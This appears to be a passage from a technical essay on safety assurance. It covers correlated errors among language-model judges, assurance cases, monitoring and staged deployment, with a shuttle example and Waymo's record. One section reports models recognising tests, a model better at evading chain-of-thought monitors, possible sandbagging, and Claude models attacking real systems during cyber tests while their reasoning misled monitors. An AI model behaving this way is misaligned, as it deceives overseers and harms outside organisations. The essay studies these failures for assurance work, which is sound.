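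The software that counts the votes can also fail, and adding models can't bring the system's pfd below that of this software. If it fails on 5% of demands, the system's estimated pfd is 8.3% to 10.8%, about the same as for Gemini alone. The vote's only wrong result in the experiment came from the rule for missing answers. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, and one of them left out a statement.

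The 267 calls provide far less evidence than 267 independent tests would. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and all 30 of Qwen's came from three. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the estimated range widened to 0.4% to 34% for the best model and 5% to 41% for the vote. The data also provide little evidence about dependence. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same substance, but with so few substances this would happen by chance more than half the time.

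### How alike the errors of different models are

A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured this dependence directly in 71 models, using about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas picking at random among the wrong answers would give 33%. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

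A standard formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding any number of similar judges could never bring this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in more than 99.9% of such cases. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and on many items those people disagreed.

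Newer models are more accurate but seem to share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were correct about 92% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Mistakes in the reference answers could account for part of this correlation, because three judges who all answered correctly would all be marked wrong.

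Suppose the shuttle's operator asks two language models to read the attendants' reports and mark any that describe a failure to stop. If each misses 10% of failures and the misses have the same correlation of 0.56, the chance that both miss a particular failure is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.56 \times 0.09 \approx 0.06$$

That is six times the 1% that multiplication gives. The correlation for reading reports could be quite different, so the operator would have to measure it on reports that people had already checked.

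Adding less similar models to a panel can make its votes more informative without necessarily making its majority verdict more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) shared few errors with small open models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of that mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, at 93.3%. The effective number describes how much information the votes contain, which a simple majority may not use well. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the full panel.

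Shared errors matter most when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version. As with the shuttle's oracle, more grading by the same judge would not correct the error.

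Comparing the judge's verdicts with human-checked answers can reveal some of these shared errors, provided the people don't make the same mistakes. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes identifying when a panel's agreement is unreliable and checking accepted claims against sources.

### When a model recognises a test

A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it can tell, every behavioural test overstates how well it will behave in use, whoever wrote the test and whatever it measures. This recognition is therefore a common cause that can undermine a whole set of tests.

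In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Its developer, Anthropic, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. A year later, OpenAI discussed the same limitation in its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and test results) for GPT-6 Astra. The November 2026 card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported even more signs of such awareness, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

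The same card reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down while it works. For this model, monitoring and behavioural tests have both become weaker evidence at the same time, so a developer has less reason to expect the monitors to catch what the tests miss.

A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently, and researchers can try to measure how much recognition matters. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent artificial or suspicious situations. Misaligned behaviour then increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of the improvement. This kind of experiment provides more evidence about the doubt that behavioural tests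 share than another such test would, although the researchers can't be sure they suppressed every relevant signal.

Some evidence doesn't depend on what the model believes about its situation. Huang's gate blocks a forbidden action whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test. Records from real use also avoid the problem, provided somebody notices the failures.

### Tests that reached real systems

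A model can also treat the real world as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. One outside partner had built all four tests. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of released versions. Isolation was the main protection, and no other was in place when the assumption that the models were isolated proved false.

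Anthropic first said in July that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, basing this on what the models wrote in their reasoning. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

When Anthropic tried new monitors on the recordings, the model's reasoning also misled the monitors that read it. They missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake, though they caught the other incidents. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. An assessor who combined the model's explanation with the verdict of a monitor that had read it would count the explanation twice.

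Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of its cybersecurity exercises had given a model both mixed signals about whether its environment was real and a task with no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such tests. In a reconstruction of the worst incident, the model involved took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real systems.

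The first search for incidents, which an AI agent helped with, covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth incident. Claude then reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. This is useful evidence, but Claude was judging other Claude models and may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to the transcripts and to its staff. People from another organisation reading the original records should be less likely to repeat the same mistakes.

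### Numbers in frontier AI safety cases

Some developers have expressed interest in writing safety cases for frontier AI. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Experts first describe how someone might use the model to cause harm. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the skills this would require and measures how well the model does on them. Each step depends on a further assumption, for instance that the tasks represent real attacks well enough.

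An argument that a model lacks an ability because it scores badly on tests has to assume that the model is trying. Mowshowitz worries that a model that recognises tests might deliberately score badly on those for dangerous abilities. Separate test suites could then all support the same false conclusion that the model lacks an ability.

Goemans and colleagues state their top claim in words, as "no unacceptable cyber risk", without a numerical limit. They argue that nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical limits for frontier AI, so connecting test scores to one would suggest more rigour than exists. They concede that a limit in words leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

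Barrett and colleagues, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify one small part of this template, the claim that a developer would take a dangerous system offline within a week. Using invented inputs, they calculated 17% confidence. Settling the doubt about whether monitoring would detect a new kind of attack raised this to 25%, while settling only the doubt about whether managers would switch the system off raised it from 17% to 20%. This example is the best argument for using numbers, because the comparison shows a safety team where its work would help most, and a decision-maker can check the arithmetic by hand.

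The case against numbers comes from the same calculation. That part of the argument has only seven elements, but to reach 95% confidence in the claim, each element needs about 99.3%:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

A complete safety case would need even higher confidence in each element, so the method makes a more thorough case harder to support. Few people could defend 99.3% confidence in a forecast of what managers will do under pressure.

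Dependence makes the total hard to interpret. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget might support monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. All three must work, and multiplying the confidence in each gives a 22% chance of success. If their failures overlap, the chance would be higher, up to 48%, which is the confidence in the weakest step.

To obtain the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried replacing human experts with language models. They assigned expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst, to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini and showed the copies each other's estimates over several rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of a public forecasting site. The researchers then used the panel to estimate how likely the main objections to the safety case were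 to hold. Repeated runs gave similar answers. For example, the panel estimated a 19% chance, give or take 5 percentage points, that a model would scheme to defeat the developer's tests of its abilities.

The 5 points measure how much the answer varied between runs, so they don't show whether 19% is right. The 50 roles also don't provide 50 independent opinions, because one model plays all of them. If the 50 copies' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the panel would be about as informative as two independent experts, and so would a panel of 5,000. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

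They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are more useful for comparisons and what-if questions than for measuring absolute confidence. That seems right for a forecast about managers, where no data exist to check the figure. Numbers from counted test results are easier to defend, provided they appear with the test conditions, as in Huang's ledger. For example, "no violations on 114 tasks, without the gate" is more useful to a decision-maker than "95% confident that the agent is safe".

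## Keeping the argument valid during operation and after changes

Suppose the hazard analysis finds no omission in the shuttle's requirement, the assessor accepts the assurance case, and the operator opens the service, keeping the shuttle in the depot whenever the roads are icy. The claim can then become false even if nobody changes the argument, because brakes wear, cameras get dirty, the weather changes and the developers release new software. The operator can work out what to monitor from the assumptions in the evidence records.

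### From assumptions to measurements

For each condition that an operator monitors, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. Three of the shuttle's assumptions might become:

| Assumption | Measurement | Threshold | Owner | Action |
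|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction is at least 0.4 | Brake test before each run; road temperature during it | Friction below 0.45, or road below 3 °C | Attendant | Slow to 4.7 m/s at once and return to the depot |
| The shuttle detects obstacles from at least 20 m | Distance at which it first detects dummy targets at surveyed points on the route | Below 23 m on any pass | Maintenance engineer | Clean and recalibrate the camera; withdraw the shuttle if the distance is below 20 m |
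| Almost no demands occur on ice | Demands logged while roadside sensors report ice | More than one in 10,000 | Safety manager | Suspend winter service and revise the rule for staying in the depot |

The first two thresholds are stricter than the limits in the proof because people need time to react. The third is based on the worst-case assumption that the shuttle fails on every icy demand. If one demand in 10,000 were icy, these failures would add 0.0001 to the pfd, a tenth of the claimed limit of 0.001.

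Tyre grip can be measured only during hard braking, so a test at the depot gives little information about wet leaves a kilometre away. The 3.8 m to spare helps, because a shuttle that detects an obstacle at 20 m can still stop in time at a friction of about 0.27. To measure detection, the engineer uses targets at known positions, because a log of ordinary obstacles would again omit the ones the shuttle missed.

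Trends matter as well as thresholds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists more frequent interventions and safety-filter activations among the signs of a shrinking margin, even when no single event counts as a failure. It also warns that monitors can fail because of stale data, wrong thresholds, interrupted service or too many alerts. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what happens when a road sensor stops reporting. The cautious choice would be to assume that the road is icy.

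### A monitor that shares the system's sensor

Suppose the shuttle's main software fails to detect one obstacle in 1,000, and the developers add a monitor that brakes if it detects an obstacle the main software has missed. In separate tests, the monitor misses one obstacle in 100. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both will miss only one in 100,000.

But the monitor uses the same camera. If half of the shuttle's misses occur when low sun blinds the camera, the monitor misses all of those too:

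$$0.001 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01) \approx 0.0005$$

That is one obstacle in 2,000, about 50 times the first estimate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022) that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects. The relevant figure is the share of this shuttle's misses that the monitor catches.

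The same problem affects the monitoring of assumptions. If the camera itself classifies the road as icy or clear, glare can hide both the ice and the fact that the shuttle has left its permitted conditions. Roadside temperature sensors cost more, but glare doesn't affect them.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the autonomous-vehicle standard, connects such measurements to the assurance case through safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold puts a particular claim in doubt. SPIs include lagging indicators of past harm, such as injuries, and leading indicators, such as near misses, which might give earlier warning.

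Leading indicators supply more data, but Bishop and colleagues regard how these indicators relate to accidents as the main uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on a falling rate of human take-overs. If the shuttle's attendant presses the stop button less often each month, the shuttle may be improving, or the attendant may be trusting it too much.

A single incident doesn't necessarily refute a claim about a rate. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this point on the blog that also carries Koopman and Wagner's *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (2020). If the assurance case allows one incident in 100 million, an operator has to check the whole fleet's history to tell whether an incident is the permitted one or part of a trend.

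Suppose the shuttle's true pfd is 0.0001. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 demands is about 10%, and the chance of at least two is 0.5%. At a pfd of 0.001, the chance of at least two rises to 26%. One failure should therefore start an investigation, and two should suspend the claim. The count matters less if the investigation finds a cause that contradicts an assumption. If the shuttle fails to stop even once for a person lying on the road, the developers know that something is wrong with the requirement or the detection software.

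### Assurance cases that change with live data

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking monitors to the boxes in an assurance-case diagram. Each monitored claim carries an identifier that connects it to the operating logs. If a monitor detects a violation, the software reopens the claim and attaches the log. It also reopens a claim if a calculated confidence score falls below a set value, such as 0.95. After a change, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then plan the repairs according to their cost and importance to safety.

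So far, only the part that works before deployment exists. It regenerates sections of the argument when results from one of the two verification tools change, and it has been demonstrated on a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The confidence scores would also have every problem of combining dependent evidence. A score that rises with each uneventful day could stay above 0.95 while the oracle misses the failures, so a direct measurement of friction is a safer trigger.

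A link to a monitoring tool can be weak evidence. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) reproduces part of the assurance case for ASPEN, a real online service. The case included the assumption that there would be no more than five users at once and the claim that the operators could detect traffic above that level. The evidence for the claim was that they had installed a monitoring program. Installing it doesn't show that the program would raise an alert at the sixth user, or that anyone would respond. For the shuttle, the evidence should include a drill in which somebody feeds the system a false friction reading of 0.3 and times the response.

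### Tracing what an update voids

Suppose release 3 has a retrained obstacle detector that finds pedestrians better but needs more computing time. To trace the effects, the assessor lists everything that has changed, including side effects such as the computing time. The assessor then searches every evidence record for each listed item, checking the system version, the assumptions, the tools and the entry on what would void the evidence.

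| Item | What the update affects | Status for release 3 | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Reaction time of up to 1 s; detection from 20 m | Uncertain | Measure both again |
| Simulator tests | The software tested | Invalid as direct evidence | Run new tests |
| Field record | Releases 1 and 2 | Uncertain | Justify any reuse |
| Monitor | The misses it has to catch | Uncertain | Measure its effectiveness again |
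| Hazard analysis | Nothing | Valid | None |

One update has put four of the five items in doubt, two of them for the same reason. Slower computing affects the proof and would also affect the simulator tests, but those ran on office computers and might not reveal it. Each extra tenth of a second in response time adds 0.8 m to the stopping distance. The shuttle can tolerate almost half a second more, but the proof covers response times only up to 1 s, so the developers would have to extend it.

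The monitor is easy to overlook because nobody changed it. Suppose release 2 missed ten obstacles in 10,000 and the monitor caught nine of them. Release 3 misses only two, but the monitor was already catching the other eight. It now catches one of the remaining two, so its effectiveness has dropped from 90% to 50%. The shuttle still hits one obstacle in 10,000, even though the detector misses only a fifth as many as before.

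*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists other changes that can void a claim, including recalibrated sensors, firmware updates, different network services, new users and newly discovered hazards. It recommends targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluating the whole system after changes to its core behaviour. A better average benchmark score does not by itself justify deploying an update. Tracing also depends on good logs. Salako and Muhammad describe tagging every decision with the software version and operating conditions. These tags would have let the shuttle's assessor separate releases 1 and 2.

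### Reusing evidence from the previous version

Repeating every test after every update would be expensive, and discarding the data from thousands of demands on the old version seems wasteful. How much those data support the new version depends on how the two versions are related. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) notes that old data reflect the old design, production, use and maintenance, and that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs what an assessor can learn from them.

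Zhao and colleagues add a belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. An assessor has prior confidence θ that the old version's pfd meets a target ε, and confidence φ that the new version's pfd is no higher than the old one's. If the old version passed *m* demands and the new one has passed *n*, the lowest confidence that the new version meets the bound *b* is very nearly

$$\frac{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{m+n}}{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{m+n}+(1-\theta)(1-b)^{m+n}+(1-\varphi)(1-b)^{n}}$$

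The numerator represents the case where both versions just meet the target. In the denominator, the term with 1 − θ represents two versions that both just break the claim, and the last term represents a faultless old version and a new one that just breaks it. The old version's passes do not reduce the last term, because a faultless old version would have passed any number of tests.

If the shuttle's requirement is sound and the assessor starts with 90% confidence that release 2 has a pfd below 0.0001, its 4,602 passes lead to these figures for release 3:

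| Confidence that release 3 is no worse | New passes needed for 99% confidence in 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 740 |
| 90% | About 3,320 |
| 80% | About 4,230 |

An assessor who could defend 90% confidence that release 3 meets the target would need only 2,663 passes by the two-point formula, without using the old results. Relying on moderate confidence in an improvement can therefore require more testing than a fresh assessment. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect for driverless cars that had already driven 69 million miles without a death. A new version needed about 19 million more miles with 99% confidence that it was no worse, and about 170 million with 80% confidence. They explain that the new version is supported only by the belief that it is no worse, which is weaker than the strong prior belief that supported the old version.

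Good results from the old version can lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one, because the better the old version looks, the more room there is for the new one to be worse. With 99% confidence that release 3 is no worse than release 2, and no new tests, the guaranteed confidence in release 3 is 98.1% after release 2's 4,602 passes, but would be 92.3% if release 2 had passed 20,000 tests. The method guarantees nothing if θ and φ add up to 100% or less.

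#### When the old record becomes the new prior

Using an assessor's beliefs about the old system's pfd as the prior for its replacement can be optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. In one of their examples, the old system's expected pfd is about 0.001. After the new system passes 100,000 tests, using the old distribution as the prior gives an expected pfd of 0.0000089. The worst case compatible with the same beliefs is 0.000026, nearly three times higher.

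This is because the old distribution includes some very unreliable systems, which a long run of passes rules out. An improvement might have turned those into moderately unreliable systems, which can survive the tests. The new system would be better in every case, but harder to distinguish from a good one by testing.

Their results also show that even a few new tests are worthwhile. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the old pfd is below 0.001 and 90% confident that the new system is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected pfd of the new system is 0.11, because the assessor has not ruled out that it always fails. Ten passed tests reduce this figure to 0.005, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.00104. Further tests cannot bring it below 0.001 unless the assessor also has some confidence that the old pfd was lower than that.

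#### When the change can only help

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes the odd result in which good experience with the old version lowers confidence in the new one. It does so by requiring a stronger belief, called unconditional improvement. The assessor's confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old must be the same for every possible value of the old version's probability of failure on demand (pfd).

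Adding a separate controller that can only apply the brakes is a good example. Unless the designers have made a mistake, the new shuttle will fail to stop only for obstacles that the old one would also have failed to stop for. As the old record grows, the guaranteed confidence in the new version approaches φ before any new tests. Passing new tests then raises this confidence as if φ were the prior confidence in the target. If φ is 95%, the shuttle would need to pass about 1,834 new tests to reach 99%.

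Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues proved this only in the limit of a very long record for the old system. Without new tests, no amount of old experience can raise confidence above φ. The belief also has to fit the change. It doesn't fit a replacement that a different team built with better methods, even if such replacements are usually safer, because a very good old system might still be safer than the new one. It also doesn't fit a change made for performance. Release 3's retrained detector doesn't fit either, since retraining can lose abilities that the old detector had.

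### Staged deployment

An operator can also limit the risk by starting small and using safe operation to justify expansion. Bishop and colleagues calculate how far ahead a safe record supports confidence, which they call the confidence horizon. The assessor needs a prior probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. If it has operated for some amount without a mishap, the chance that it will operate for *k* times that amount without one is at least

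$$\min_{0\le y\le 1}\ \frac{P+(1-P)\,y^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,y}$$

Here *y* is the chance that a faulty system would have survived so far. Since *y* is unknown, the method uses the value that gives the worst result. With *P* at 92% and *k* at 5, that result is about 95%, so a fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months can run for another ten months at that level of confidence.

Growth uses up the horizon faster, because more vehicles cover the same amount of operation in less time. If vehicles join at a constant rate from the start, the total amount of operation grows with the square of the time, and the horizon shrinks from five times the elapsed period to

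$$\sqrt{5+1}-1 \approx 1.45$$

times. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years, which supports another ten years at that fleet size. Then ten new vehicles start to arrive each month, and the horizon drops to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year limits the drop to about 15 months. An operator can use this to decide how quickly to expand.

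The method suits a self-driving truck in a mine better than the shuttle, since few people would give a learned obstacle detector a 92% chance of having no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing the assumption of perfection with a very low pfd, which works as long as the chance of failure stays negligible. For a pfd of 0.0001, that is only about 100 demands, by which point the chance of at least one failure is about 1%.

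The horizon also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. It no longer holds after a software update unless the developers can show that the update does no harm, and safe operation in summer is little evidence of safety in winter. A single mishap destroys the confidence completely. Bishop and colleagues defend this total loss for the early period, when an acceptably safe vehicle should have no mishaps, but a large fleet will eventually have some even if it is safe enough. They leave the intermediate period, when such mishaps begin to occur, to further research.

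### Waymo's record

Waymo has grown in roughly this way, and its latest crash comparison runs to June 2026. Of its 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo reports 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The outcomes are far better than the human benchmark:

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance |
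|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | About 182 | About 1,023 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions | 15 | About 404 |

The first row uses the rates in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles. The second uses Waymo's figures of 55 fewer serious crashes and a 95% reduction. Three serious crashes is a small count, but chance alone can't explain the difference. If the benchmark is right and crashes are independent, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

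The miles come from many software releases, though. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so a release that the whole fleet used for six weeks would cover about 23 million. Human drivers would have about 87 injury crashes over that distance but only about five serious ones. Waymo could quickly notice a large rise in injury crashes after a release, but would need longer to notice a rise in serious ones.

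The record also covers only particular roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the vehicles stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. El Español reports that Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. An assessor could use the American miles as evidence for Toronto only if they believed the vehicles would be no less safe there. That belief would be hard to defend for winter, because the present cities get so little snow.

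Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, argue that it is not enough for an automated vehicle to be safer than a human driver on average. The vehicle can reduce total harm and still shift some of it onto people who were safer before, or have a specific feature that is unreasonably dangerous.

#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past such a bus. Cameras on school buses in Austin had recorded at least 19 of these violations since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo told the school district that it had updated the software.

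Nobody reported an injury in these cases, so they don't appear in the crash comparison. An SPI that counted crashes would have stayed well below its threshold, while one that counted illegal passes would have exceeded it. The cases after the update also show why a developer shouldn't assume a repair has worked. The buses' cameras were a useful check because they shared no sensors or software with the vehicles.

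#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo vehicles stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for confirmation to remote staff. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

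Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller. The step relied on remote staff answering quickly, an assumption that became false as the fleet grew, without any change to the vehicles. Suppose ten members of staff each need 30 seconds per request. If 20 vehicles ask at once, the last gets its answer after a minute, but if 200 ask, the last waits ten minutes. Stopping may be a safe response to uncertainty for a single vehicle, but it can block an ambulance when a whole fleet does it.

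#### Motorway roadworks

In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its vehicles drove around roadworks. Federal data listed no Waymo crash connected with motorway roadworks in Phoenix, according to the newspaper article *Data*. Leading indicators are meant to let an operator withdraw from a condition before it causes a recorded crash. The crash comparison could not have prompted the decision, because it leaves out motorways.

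### Conditions that affect the whole fleet

Waymo's average is strong evidence about ordinary driving, in which thousands of vehicles meet different situations on different days, but much weaker evidence about conditions that affect every vehicle at once. During a citywide power cut, the vehicles run the same software and depend on the same remote staff, so they are not independent tests, and the relevant sample size is the number of power cuts. If a fleet had come through three power cuts without an injury, the failure-free testing formula would give 95% confidence only that the chance of an injury in the next one is below 53%.

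A fleet's average crash rate could still look good after a disaster. Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles, according to Infobae. If a faulty update caused one in 20 of them to have an injury crash on the same afternoon, those 200 crashes would more than double the total in Waymo's record, but the comparison would still show 63% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This calculation supports Koopman's criticism, quoted by Infobae, that dashboards of aggregate figures can play down unusual cases.

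Operators can look for such conditions the way the shuttle's assessor looked for shared assumptions, by asking what all the vehicles depend on. These dependencies would include software releases, maps, mobile networks, remote staff, satellite positioning and the weather. Operators can rehearse the loss of each one, for example by sending the remote staff 200 simulated requests at once. Releasing software to a small part of the fleet first limits the damage from a bad update, but it doesn't protect against a power cut. Operators should also set a threshold for the waiting time for remote help and make someone responsible for it. Before adding more vehicles, they should work out how long the wait would be in a citywide failure.
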